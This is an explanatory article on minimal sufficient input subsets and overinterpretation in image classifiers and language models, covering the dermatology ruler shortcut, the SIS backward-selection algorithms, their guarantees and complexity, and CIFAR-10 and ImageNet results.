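# Minimal sufficient evidence and brittleness in trained classifiers and language models

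## Background: confidence, benchmarks and evidence in an input

A trained machine-learning model can often reach a confident answer from a small part of its input, such as scattered pixels from a photograph or a few words from a question. Researchers look for such parts to find out what a model's decisions depend on and whether the model is likely to keep working when its inputs change. In a much-cited example, the output of a skin-cancer classifier from Stanford University depended partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler.

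### The ruler in the photograph

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) described the classifier in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They assembled 129,450 clinical images and trained a convolutional neural network, the standard design for images at the time, using only pixels and disease labels. On photographs with a biopsy-proven diagnosis, it did about as well as the 21 or more dermatologists they compared it with.

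Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast later that year that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler next to it. Dermatologists get out a ruler when a lesion worries them, so photographs with rulers showed cancers more often than other photographs did. Novoa repeated the explanation in an interview for Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*.

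*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on folklore about neural networks, notes that the original paper does not mention rulers. Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, traced the story to the researchers' own account, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. Narla and colleagues wrote that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and blamed the dataset. They listed rulers among the things that vary between photographs, along with camera angle, blur, pen marks and lighting.

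That is a fairly modest claim, and later accounts have made it stronger. In a version that Alex quotes, the ruler is the single most influential thing the model was looking for. Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* says the network was "actually" looking for a ruler. Even *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) says the classifier based its decisions on rulers, citing the Daily Beast article. But the passage in the letter doesn't give the size of the effect, and it remains unclear how the Stanford group noticed the pattern or whether they fixed it. A classifier that leans slightly towards "malignant" when an image contains a ruler is different from a ruler detector. Telling them apart requires asking what in the input a decision depends on, and that takes some vocabulary.

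### Features, probabilities and confidence

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a set of numbers, divided into units called features. For an image, the features are usually the pixels. Esteva and colleagues resized every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 89,401 features, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A ruler in a photograph is a patch of pixels that a person groups under one name, not a feature in this sense, and the training labels did not include that name.

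The model outputs a list of probabilities, where $f_c(x)$ is the probability it assigns to class $c$ on input $x$. These values are never negative and sum to 1 over the classes. The Stanford network had 757 fine-grained disease classes, and the researchers added up the relevant ones to get a probability of malignancy, $P$. They counted a lesion as malignant when $P$ reached a cut-off $t$. A low cut-off gives high sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions classified as malignant) but low specificity (the share of benign lesions classified as benign), and a high cut-off does the reverse. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all cut-offs, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on each task.

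Whether a ruler's influence on the model changes the diagnosis depends on the cut-off. Suppose a ruler raises $P$ from 0.30 to 0.45. The diagnosis flips if the cut-off is 0.4 but stays the same if it is 0.5, although the ruler has the same influence on the model in both cases.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, which may differ from the chance that the prediction is right. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. An overconfident model gets fewer right. Calibration is an average over a population of inputs, usually the test set, so a calibrated model may still be overconfident on one kind of photograph and underconfident on another. It may also be miscalibrated on inputs from outside that population, such as photographs with nine tenths of their pixels blanked out. If a model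 stays 99% confident on such photographs, its predictions may still be right less than 99% of the time.

### Test sets and what they leave out

Researchers measure accuracy on a test set, which they keep out of training. Esteva and colleagues used image metadata and visual similarity to link pictures of the same lesion, and made sure that no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. The test images came from Stanford Hospital, a library at the University of Edinburgh and the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. But all three sources had also contributed to the wider dataset.

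Even when the training and test sets contain different lesions, both reflect the habits of the people who photographed them. If dermatologists at a hospital measure the lesions that worry them, rulers will correlate with malignancy in both sets, and a network that responds to rulers will score higher on the test. *What is AI?*, an article on machine learning in dermatology, describes training and testing on the same dataset as a closed-loop system. The textbook chapter *Datasets* makes the more general point that a dataset is part of how practitioners formulate a problem and implicitly determines which problem they solve. The Stanford group wanted to recognize cancer, but their data posed the problem of identifying which photographs in a collection were labeled malignant, and a ruler is good evidence for that.

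Problems arise under distribution shift, when the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of inputs and labels differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. Novoa and colleagues hoped to run the classifier on smartphones, which would involve such a shift. People who photograph a mole at home have no particular reason to include a ruler, and those who do, say to track the mole's growth, may get a false alarm.

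The ruler did not necessarily make the classifier worse at its original job. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* raises the question of whether dermatologists will ever stop measuring worrisome lesions. If they don't, and the classifier stays in clinics like the ones that supplied its data, the ruler will still carry information about what a doctor thought, and using it could even help. Whether a cue does harm depends on where the model is used, which nobody can determine from the model alone.

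### Language models as classifiers

A language model fits the same description, with many more classes. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token $w$ in its vocabulary, it returns $p(w \mid w_1, \ldots, w_n)$, the probability that $w$ comes next after the $n$ tokens so far. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. In basic training on text, nobody has to write labels, because the correct class is the token that came next in the text. The features are the tokens of the prompt.

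To get a diagnosis out of such a model, one compares the probabilities of the possible answers. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, did this with models that accept both images and text. They supplied a photograph with a question about whether the lesion was benign or malignant, then scored those two words as completions. An answer may span several tokens, so they averaged the log-probability over its length $L$:

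$$S = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its image and $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. Without the division, a longer answer would score lower just because its probability is a product of more numbers below 1.

Confidence is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. Suppose the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.009 and "benign" 0.001, with the other 99% on words that don't answer the question. Rescaling the two candidates to sum to 1 yields 90% confidence in malignancy. That may be a sensible way to force a choice, but it is not the same as the model giving "malignant" a probability of 0.9 before rescaling.

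### Spurious cues, shortcuts and overinterpretation

The ruler is a spurious cue, meaning a feature or group of features that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Surgical pen marks are another. *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology* explains that doctors often make them during a biopsy, and mostly biopsy lesions they already suspect. The correlation is real, despite the word "spurious", but it arises because of the doctor's suspicion, and the mark is not part of the disease. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue in place of the intended task, for instance "call it malignant if there is a ruler". Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use "shortcut learning" for neural networks' tendency to exploit such associations.

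Carter and colleagues introduced the term overinterpretation for a confident decision based on input features that mean nothing to a person. The ruler is an awkward illustration of this, because anybody can recognize a ruler and make a decent guess at why it is there. Elsewhere in the same paper, they distinguish their subject from earlier work on networks that had picked up source tags and padding in images, because a person can interpret those features. Their own cases are sparse sets of pixels that don't resemble any object. These are harder to guard against than rulers, because a reviewer checking for suspicious objects would not know what to look for.

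Overinterpretation is easy to confuse with some older problems. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training examples that do not recur in the test set, so its test accuracy drops. Overinterpretation can leave test accuracy unchanged because the patterns the model relies on also occur in the test set. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have also synthesized images that look like noise or abstract patterns but that models classify with high confidence. Both methods add something that was never in the data, whereas the pixels in a case of overinterpretation keep their values from the original photograph.

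This last contrast is slightly blurred. Showing that some pixels are enough by themselves requires masking the rest, which means replacing, deleting or blanking them so that the model no longer receives their values. The resulting image is artificial, even though the remaining pixels come unchanged from a real photograph.

### Sufficiency, reliance and predictiveness

"The classifier used the ruler" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

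Predictiveness is a property of the data, not of a model. A cue is predictive if the label is more or less probable when the cue is present. Narla and colleagues asserted that rulers were predictive in their dataset. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in a different dataset, the ISIC 2019 skin-cancer collection, where 260 of the 25,331 images contain a ruler. This correlation doesn't show whether a given network uses rulers. Janizek and colleagues describe how an auditor could mistake correlation for use. A model might detect pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs and ignore the marker in the corner of the X-ray. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where one type of marker happens to go with pneumonia, the model's output will correlate with the marker. A method based only on correlations will then report the marker as important, although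 adding or removing it would not change the output.

A model relies on a cue if its output on ordinary inputs changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested this directly in a commercial skin-cancer network, not the Stanford one, by digitally adding scale bars from six different sources to images of the same 130 lesions. Without a bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the network classified all 107 benign moles as malignant. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The AUC fell significantly for only two of the bars, so for some of the others the network may have ranked the lesions much as before while giving them all higher malignancy scores.

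This is far better evidence of reliance than anything published about the Stanford classifier, but it doesn't establish where the reliance came from. The network may have learned from its training images that scale bars go with cancer, or it may respond badly to a pasted-on graphic unlike anything in those images. Either explanation fits the difference between the bars. A 2025 audit, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examined the internal units of another skin-lesion network and found one that responds to scale bars and has slightly more weight for melanoma than for other diagnoses.

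Sufficiency concerns how the model responds to a cue alone. Let $x_S$ be the input with everything outside the subset $S$ masked. Then $S$ is sufficient for class $c$ if $f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold that the investigator chooses beforehand. A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a minimal subset that meets this condition. Carter and colleagues suggest, as a thought experiment, that one might expose the Stanford classifier's fault by finding that the ruler's pixels alone suffice for the same confident answer. They did not run this experiment on that network.

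Two invented classifiers show that a classifier can rely on a feature that isn't sufficient for its prediction, and that the reverse is also possible. The first computes the probability of malignancy as $\sigma(-3 + 2r + 4b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $r$ is 1 if there is a ruler and $b$ is 1 if the lesion has an irregular border. With both present, the probability is 0.95. Removing the ruler lowers it to 0.73, so the classifier relies on the ruler. But the ruler alone gives only 0.27, well below a sufficiency threshold of 0.9. The wording of Narla and colleagues would fit this kind of classifier. The second classifier returns 0.99 if there is a ruler or an irregular border, and 0.01 otherwise. On a photograph with both, the ruler alone is sufficient, but removing it doesn't change the output because the border alone is also sufficient.

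Evidence can also be sufficient without being predictive. A network returns probabilities for any input, even a mostly grey square with a few coloured dots, and a high probability there may be weak evidence of how such dots relate to labels in real photographs. Sufficiency is a useful starting point because anyone who can query a model and read its confidence can test it, one masked input at a time, without a list of suspect features or access to the training data.

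## How the smallest sufficient part of an input is found

Testing whether a given subset of an input is sufficient takes one query to the model. Finding a small sufficient subset is much harder, because even a 32-by-32-pixel image has $2^{1024}$ subsets of pixels, or about $10^{308}$. Practical search methods test only a tiny fraction of these and don't guarantee that the subset they find is the smallest.

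### Criteria for a sufficient input subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets in *What made you do this?*, before the same four researchers turned to overinterpretation. Their method applies only to inputs that reach the threshold to begin with, so $f(x) \geq \tau$, where $f$ is the model's confidence in one chosen class. For such an input they look for a collection of subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_K$ that share no features and meet three criteria:

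1. Each subset is sufficient, meaning that $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$.
2. Each subset is minimal, meaning that no proper subset $S'$ of $S_k$ has $f(x_{S'}) \geq \tau$.
3. The collection is complete, meaning that $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ holds all the features outside the collection.

Completeness ensures that the model no longer reaches the decision when every subset in the collection is masked. Without this requirement, a search could stop after finding one subset and give the impression that the rest of the input held no evidence.

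A subset can meet the second criterion, minimality, even when a smaller subset made of other features is also sufficient. The researchers say in their introduction that they want a subset with the fewest possible features, but neither the criteria nor the algorithm guarantees that.

To mask a feature, they replace it with its average value in the data. Replacing it with values drawn at random from the data changed predictions by about as much, but they chose the average because it takes less computation and gives the same answer every time. Zeros changed predictions more, which they took as a sign that zeros carry information. Whether a model can sensibly classify an image masked by any method is disputed. The documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the procedure, advises users to check that the model's prediction on a fully masked input is uninformative. If the model's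 score on that input already reaches $\tau$, the decision is a kind of default, and the procedure returns no subset.

### Masking features one at a time

The search consists of three routines. BackSelect starts with a set $S$ of visible features, at first all of them. It tries masking each one on its own, and then permanently masks the feature whose loss lowers confidence least:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in S} f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}})$$

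The procedure repeats this with the remaining features until all of them are masked. It puts each masked feature on a stack, so the last ones masked are on top.

FindSIS then works in the opposite direction, starting from the fully masked input and unmasking features from the top of the stack until confidence reaches $\tau$. SIScollection runs both routines, masks the subset they found, and repeats the process on the remaining features until confidence on those features alone falls below $\tau$.

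BackSelect keeps removing features after confidence drops below the threshold because confidence can recover as more features disappear. *What made you do this?* shows this with a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and a threshold of 0.7. The full sweep found a subset that the network classified as a 9 with confidence 0.704. Stopping when confidence first fell below the threshold would have produced a much larger subset.

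### A worked example

Suppose an input has four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the threshold is 0.9. The model's confidence is 0.95 if $a$ and $b$ are both visible. Otherwise it is 0.92 if $c$ is visible, and 0.3 if not. The first run of BackSelect goes as follows.

| Visible features | Confidence if the model loses one more | Feature masked |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c, d$ | $a$: 0.92, $b$: 0.92, $c$: 0.95, $d$: 0.95 | $c$ |
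| $a, b, d$ | $a$: 0.3, $b$: 0.3, $d$: 0.95 | $d$ |
| $a, b$ | $a$: 0.3, $b$: 0.3 | $a$ |
| $b$ | $b$: 0.3 | $b$ |

Two ties, between $c$ and $d$ and later between $a$ and $b$, are broken in the table by masking the earlier feature first, as in seqgra. FindSIS now restores $b$, which leaves confidence at 0.3, and then $a$, which brings it to 0.95. The first subset is $\{a, b\}$.

With those two masked, $c$ and $d$ still give 0.92, so SIScollection continues. BackSelect masks $d$ and then $c$, FindSIS restores $c$, and the second subset is $\{c\}$. Only $d$ remains, and it gives 0.3, so the search ends.

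The procedure finds $\{a, b\}$ first, although $\{c\}$ is half the size. Both are minimal, since neither $a$ nor $b$ is sufficient alone. BackSelect discards $c$ at the first step because masking $c$ would leave 0.95, while masking $a$ would leave 0.92. Masking either would keep the decision, but BackSelect always takes the higher value, and this rule doesn't account for the fact that $c$ could replace two other features.

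*What made you do this?* shows that when a model's confidence is the highest of several scores, each based on its own group of features, SIScollection returns the groups in order of their scores, regardless of size. This is the intended behavior, and it means the size of the first SIS is only an upper bound on how few features the model needs.

A forward search, which starts from nothing and adds whichever feature raises confidence most, would find $\{c\}$ immediately, but it has trouble with features that raise confidence only in combination. If $c$ were absent, $a$, $b$ and $d$ would each give a confidence of 0.3 alone, so a forward search could not distinguish $a$ from the useless $d$. Backward selection handles this case well because it evaluates $a$ and $b$ together before removing either. If the threshold were 0.93 instead of 0.9, $\{c\}$ would no longer be sufficient and the collection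 would contain only $\{a, b\}$.

### What the two propositions guarantee

By Proposition 1 in *What made you do this?*, masking any single feature of a returned subset drops confidence below $\tau$, and no smaller subset in the sweep that produced it is sufficient. The second claim holds because FindSIS retraces the sweep from its smallest sets upwards and stops at the first sufficient one. The first claim then follows because BackSelect tried removing each feature from that subset and chose the removal that left confidence highest, which was still below $\tau$.

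This makes each SIS locally minimal, which is less than the second criterion requires. Removing any one feature may break the decision even though removing two would preserve it. Suppose a model has confidence 0.95 when $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all visible, 0.92 when only $u$ is, 0.6 when only $v$ and $w$ are, and 0.3 otherwise. BackSelect masks $u$ first, because that leaves the highest confidence, 0.6, and it never tries $u$ alone. FindSIS then returns all three features, although $u$ alone is sufficient. The model is odd, since revealing $v$ cancels the effect of $u$. But the MNIST example shows that real networks can also gain confidence as features are removed, so this behavior can't be ruled out for them.

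Proposition 2 is the completeness claim that masking $S^*$, the union of all the returned subsets, brings confidence below $\tau$ whenever $S^*$ does not cover the whole input. The printed algorithm does not satisfy this. After finding $S_k$ and masking it, SIScollection checks whether confidence on the remaining features is below $\tau$ and, if so, returns $S_1, \ldots, S_{k-1}$, omitting the subset it has just found. In the four-feature example it would return only $\{a, b\}$, and masking those two leaves confidence at 0.92. For an input with a single SIS, it would return no subsets.

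The last index should be $k$, or the check should come at the start of each round. The error seems to be only in the write-up. In seqgra's worked example, the "model" computes the length of the vector (0.1, 10, 5) and the threshold is 1. The documented result contains both the 10 and the 5, but the printed rule would omit the 5. The overinterpretation paper's pseudocode has the same error, but it can't have affected that paper's results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, because Carter and colleagues used FindSIS there to look for only one subset per image.

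Even a complete collection may omit many sufficient subsets, because its members can't overlap. If a model is confident whenever at least 10 of its 20 features are visible, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets, and SIScollection returns two of them. Proposition 2 also covers only the leftover features taken together. A subset of them could still be sufficient alone if the rest were suppressing its effect.

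### Comparison with cheaper rankings

Backward selection recomputes the effect of every remaining feature after each removal. Scoring each feature once and building the subset from the top scores would take less computation, but it can fail badly when evidence is redundant. For the classifier that responds to either a ruler or an irregular border, each would score zero on a photograph with both, the same as a patch of bare skin, because removing one leaves the other.

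*What made you do this?* compared the two approaches on a network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews. The alternative rankings came from masking each word once, from integrated gradients (which add up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one) and from LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input). Subsets from these rankings often fell far short of the threshold when they had as many words as the SIS. When the researchers added enough words to meet the threshold, the subsets became much longer than the SIS.

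A test on DNA came closer to checking the subsets against a known answer. The researchers trained a separate network on each of 422 datasets. Each dataset records which 101-letter stretches of DNA a particular protein binds to. The JASPAR database contains known binding patterns for such proteins, and the SIS matched these patterns significantly better than the subsets from the other methods did. For one protein the most common subset was GCTGAGTCAT, an unbroken run of ten letters, though nothing in the search favours neighbouring letters. So backward selection can recover real evidence when a network has learned it. However, these inputs were short, with four possible letters at each position, and there was usually just one SIS per sequence. An image has far more possible subsets, so the search has more chances to find a strange one.

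### Cost, and Batched Gradient SIS

For $p$ features, BackSelect evaluates the model $p$ times in its first step, $p - 1$ times in the second, and so on, so finding each subset takes $p(p+1)/2$ evaluations, which is of order $p^2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and needs 524,800 evaluations, which took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds. A 299-by-299 ImageNet photograph has 89,401 pixels and needs about 4 billion. At the same speed, that would take roughly three to five days, and networks for ImageNet are slower. Running the evaluations within each step in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation.

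Batched Gradient SIS, which they developed for ImageNet, saves work in two ways. Let $M$ be a mask with one entry per pixel, 0 for visible and 1 for masked, so that the model receives $x \odot (1 - M)$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (Zero stands for the average pixel here, because they normalize the images first.) Instead of trying each pixel, the algorithm computes the gradient of confidence with respect to $M$. By the chain rule, its entry for pixel $i$ is

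$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i} = -\sum_{c} x_{i,c} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'_{i,c}}$$

where $x'$ is the partly masked image and $c$ runs over the red, green and blue values. A large positive entry predicts that masking the pixel will raise confidence, and a large negative one that it will lower it. One backward pass through the network yields all the entries at once.

Masking the $k$ pixels with the highest entries at each step, instead of one, also reduces computation. A full sweep then takes about $p/k$ gradient evaluations. With $k = 100$, that is 895 for an ImageNet image, and a batch of 32 images took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

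This method has a weaker guarantee. FindSIS still runs the model on the subset it returns, so the subset is certain to be sufficient, but it may not be minimal. A gradient describes the effect of dimming a pixel very slightly, while the algorithm blanks it out completely, along with 99 others that may interact with it. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting subsets may be larger than those of the original method. FindSIS also restores pixels in blocks of 100, so it can restore up to 99 more than it needs to. Proposition 1 no longer applies, even with $k = 1$, because the algorithm never compares all the ways of removing one pixel.

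### Delta debugging

Software testers had met a similar problem long before. When a program crashes on a long input, they want the shortest version of that input that still makes it crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm for this is called minimizing delta debugging, or ddmin. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) set it out in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, where they use it to shorten the examples in prompts for language models. It needs a test with a yes-or-no result. For a crash the test is whether the program still crashes, and for a classifier it could be whether confidence is still at least $\tau$. The steps are:

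1. Split the current input into $n$ segments, starting with $n = 2$.
2. Test each segment alone. If one passes, keep only that segment and return to $n = 2$.
3. If none passes, test the input without each segment in turn. If what remains passes, keep it and reduce $n$ by one, though never below 2.
4. If that fails too, double $n$, up to the number of features left, and try again. Stop once the segments are single features and no removal passes.

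The result is locally minimal, which testers call 1-minimal. On the four-feature example, ddmin tests $\{a, b\}$ first, gets 0.95, and can't reduce it further. If the features came in the order $c, d, a, b$, it would test $\{c, d\}$ first and end with $\{c\}$. BackSelect finds $\{a, b\}$ first in either order, because it compares confidences, while ddmin only checks whether they pass. On the model with $u$, $v$ and $w$, ddmin does better than BackSelect, because it eventually tests $u$ alone.

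Its main advantage is speed when the evidence is concentrated. If one pixel out of 1,024 is sufficient, whatever else is visible, ten rounds of halving will find it in at most 20 tests. If the necessary features are scattered across the input, most large cuts fail and the number of tests can again grow with $p^2$. Segments also make more sense for text or program code, where neighbours tend to belong together, than for a list of pixels.

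### Sufficiency under every completion, or most

The methods so far judge a subset by what the model does when the missing features take one particular set of values. A stricter definition lets them take any values at all. Let $F(x)$ be the class that the model assigns, and let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be an input with the values of $x$ on $S$ and those of some other input $z$ elsewhere. Then $S$ is a sufficient reason for $F(x)$ if

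$$F(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Researchers call a minimal set of this kind an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from Boolean logic. No change to the rest of the input can alter the decision, which masking an image can't guarantee.

That guarantee is often too demanding. For a photograph, "every $z$" includes images of pure noise and images with another object pasted over most of the frame, so a sufficient reason may have to include nearly all the pixels. The probabilistic version requires only that the decision survive most completions. If $z$ comes from a distribution $D$, then $S$ is a $\delta$-sufficient reason when

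$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left(F(z) = F(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right) \geq \delta$$

A small change to the four-feature example separates the three definitions. Suppose $d$ has a third possible value, besides its original value and the mask, that lowers confidence to 0.1 whatever the other features are. This value occurs in 5% of inputs, independently of the other features. Then $\{c\}$ is still an SIS, because masking $d$ never gives it the third value. $\{c\}$ is not a sufficient reason under every completion, but $\{c, d\}$ is. $\{c\}$ is also a $\delta$-sufficient reason for any $\delta$ up to 0.95.

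### How hard the exact problems are

Under the every-completion definition, a sufficient reason stays sufficient when a feature is added, because adding one only narrows the set of possible completions. This property, monotonicity, makes greedy deletion reliable. If no single feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, no larger group can be either, so when a set is locally minimal, no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

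Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) explain in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the probabilistic version loses this property. For example, the ruler-or-border classifier calls a photograph with an irregular border and no ruler malignant. If rulers and irregular borders each occur independently in half of all photographs, the classifier calls a random photograph malignant with probability 0.75. Fixing the absence of a ruler lowers that probability to 0.5. The empty set is therefore a $\delta$-sufficient reason for $\delta = 0.7$, but the set containing only the ruler feature isn't. As a result, greedy deletion can get stuck at a set that has a smaller sufficient one inside it, as it does in SIS.

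The table gives the known results for two kinds of model. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems of the form "is there a subset for which the decision holds under every completion?" and is at least as hard as NP.

| Sufficient set sought | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, every completion | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |
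| Minimal, every completion | polynomial | $p$ queries, each NP-complete |
| Minimal, most completions, one input | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Minimal, most completions, average over inputs | polynomial (independent features) | polynomial (finite dataset) |

Barceló and colleagues proved the results for the smallest set in 2020. In 2022, Arenas and colleagues showed that finding probabilistic sufficient reasons is hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret, and even when all inputs are equally likely. The problem is harder still for classifiers written as logical formulas, where checking a single subset involves counting completions, as Wäldchen and colleagues found in 2021.

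Bassan, Huang and Katz added results for averages, where one fixed set of features must preserve the decision with probability $\delta$ on average over all inputs. Monotonicity holds again for this average. In the ruler-or-border case, the average probability that a random completion keeps the original decision is 0.625 with nothing fixed and 0.75 with the ruler feature fixed. Fixing that feature lowers the probability for the photograph with a border and no ruler, but raises it for the others by more in total. Greedy deletion therefore works, and for a finite dataset it runs in polynomial time on any model that is itself fast to run.

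A fixed set of pixel positions for all photographs can't show which pixels determined the classification of a particular one. For single inputs, they proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set within a bounded factor of the smallest size, for either neural networks or ensembles of trees. This holds even when the completions come from a dataset with only one example. Such a dataset supplies one replacement value for each feature, much as a mask does, so the same hardness result applies to finding the smallest SIS. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier for particular networks.

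### Provable subsets for neural networks

For real networks, the every-completion definition requires a verifier, a program that proves that an output can't change while the input stays within given limits. The standard method starts with all the features fixed and goes through them once. It frees a feature if the verifier can prove that the decision still holds, and otherwise keeps it fixed. One pass is enough because, by monotonicity, a feature that couldn't be freed earlier can't be freed later. The result depends on the order of the features, and like ddmin's, it may not be the smallest. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), who describe a faster way to use a verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, start with the features to which the output is least sensitive.

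Each of these queries takes a lot of computation, so the method first runs it on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the small network returns a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. In a toy example with two classes and three features, fixing two of the features puts one class between 31 and 59 and the other between 12 and 28. These ranges don't overlap, so the third feature can't change the decision. If the ranges overlap, the method looks for an input that changes the small network's decision and tries it on the original network. If the original network's decision also changes, the feature being tested stays fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query. This approach cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image benchmarks.

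They also used 100 images from each benchmark to test how often an ordinary SIS passes the verifier's check. The provable subsets in the table come from runs with a time limit, so some might have shrunk further with more time.

| Benchmark | Pixels per image | Mean size of provable subset | SIS that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 204 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,024 | 308 | 0% |
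| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1,024 | 231 | 6% |

The standard version of SIS uses one fixed mask for the missing features and samples nothing, so the paper is not quite right to attribute the low pass rates to a sampling heuristic. More importantly, the check let each missing pixel move by at most 0.01 from its original value, or 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust, rather than take any value. An SIS fails the check if some combination of these tiny changes flips the decision. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such adversarial examples, so an SIS can fail and still be sufficient under its own mask.

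A provable subset has the opposite limitation. It guarantees that small changes to the other pixels won't change the decision, but all of those pixels remain in the picture. The proof does not cover replacing them with the dataset average, which would change many of them by much more than 0.01.

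## What image classifiers need to see

Carter and colleagues used these searches to find out how little of a photograph an image classifier needs. In their 2021 NeurIPS paper, networks trained on CIFAR-10 often classified images with 99% confidence when only about 25 of the 1,024 pixels were visible. They then tested whether new networks could learn from these pixels alone, whether people could recognize the images from them, and whether other networks responded to them in the same way.

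### Two kinds of subset

Carter and colleagues trained three designs of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, ship and bird. The designs were ResNet20 (0.27 million parameters), ResNet18 (11.2 million) and VGG16 (14.7 million), and they trained each one five times from different random starting weights. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, they mainly used a pre-trained Inception v3 network that classifies about 77% of the validation images correctly. They repeated some tests on a ResNet50.

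Carter, Jain and colleagues used backward selection for two purposes. The first was to find an SIS for each image that a network already classified confidently, with a confidence threshold of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet. Between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images met the threshold, depending on the network (*Supplementary Material*). So did 23,080 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The second purpose was to reduce every image, confidently classified or not, to the pixels that backward selection would remove last, keeping 5% of the pixels (51) on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

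In both cases the search was designed to preserve confidence in the class the network had predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, so the true label did not influence which pixels remained.

### About 25 pixels on CIFAR-10

The average SIS covered 2.4% of the image for ResNet20, 2.5% for ResNet18 and 2.2% for VGG16. That is 22 to 26 pixels, which look like scattered dots to a person.

ResNet18 classified 94.76% of images correctly from the 5% subsets, compared with 95.17% from whole images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. The close match with whole-image accuracy partly follows from the method, because a search that preserves the network's predictions also preserves its mistakes. It is still surprising that so few pixels can be enough to preserve the predictions. Average confidence rose slightly, by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for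 VGG16. Confidence can rise because backward selection first discards the pixels that lower it.

Networks like these tend to be overconfident, so predictions made with 99% confidence may be right less than 99% of the time. Carter and colleagues therefore recalibrated one network of each design with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The average SIS grew to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18, still far too little for a person to recognize. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048. The VGG16 result depended heavily on overconfidence, while the ResNet results held up fairly well.

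They also tried a network that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples, since earlier work had suggested that such networks respond to more meaningful features. It too was at least 99% confident on sparse, meaningless-looking subsets of pixels. The evidence is a few example images, with no average subset size and no retraining test. So adversarial training doesn't rule out overinterpretation, but it could make overinterpretation rarer.

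### Borders and backgrounds on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin (the tall fur hat) to 40% for English foxhound.

Carter and colleagues describe several cases in which most of the SIS lay outside the object:

- For a pizza, it followed the shape of the plate and the table around it. They worried that the network would do badly with other round things on tables.
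- For a giant panda, it included bamboo, which probably appears in many of ImageNet's panda photographs.
- For a traffic light and a street sign, it consisted of pixels in the sky.

Like the ruler, bamboo is a cue that people can recognize, so it isn't a very good example of overinterpretation. The patches of sky are a better example. In all of these cases, though, the experiment showed only that the background was sufficient, and the panda's face, for instance, might have been sufficient too.

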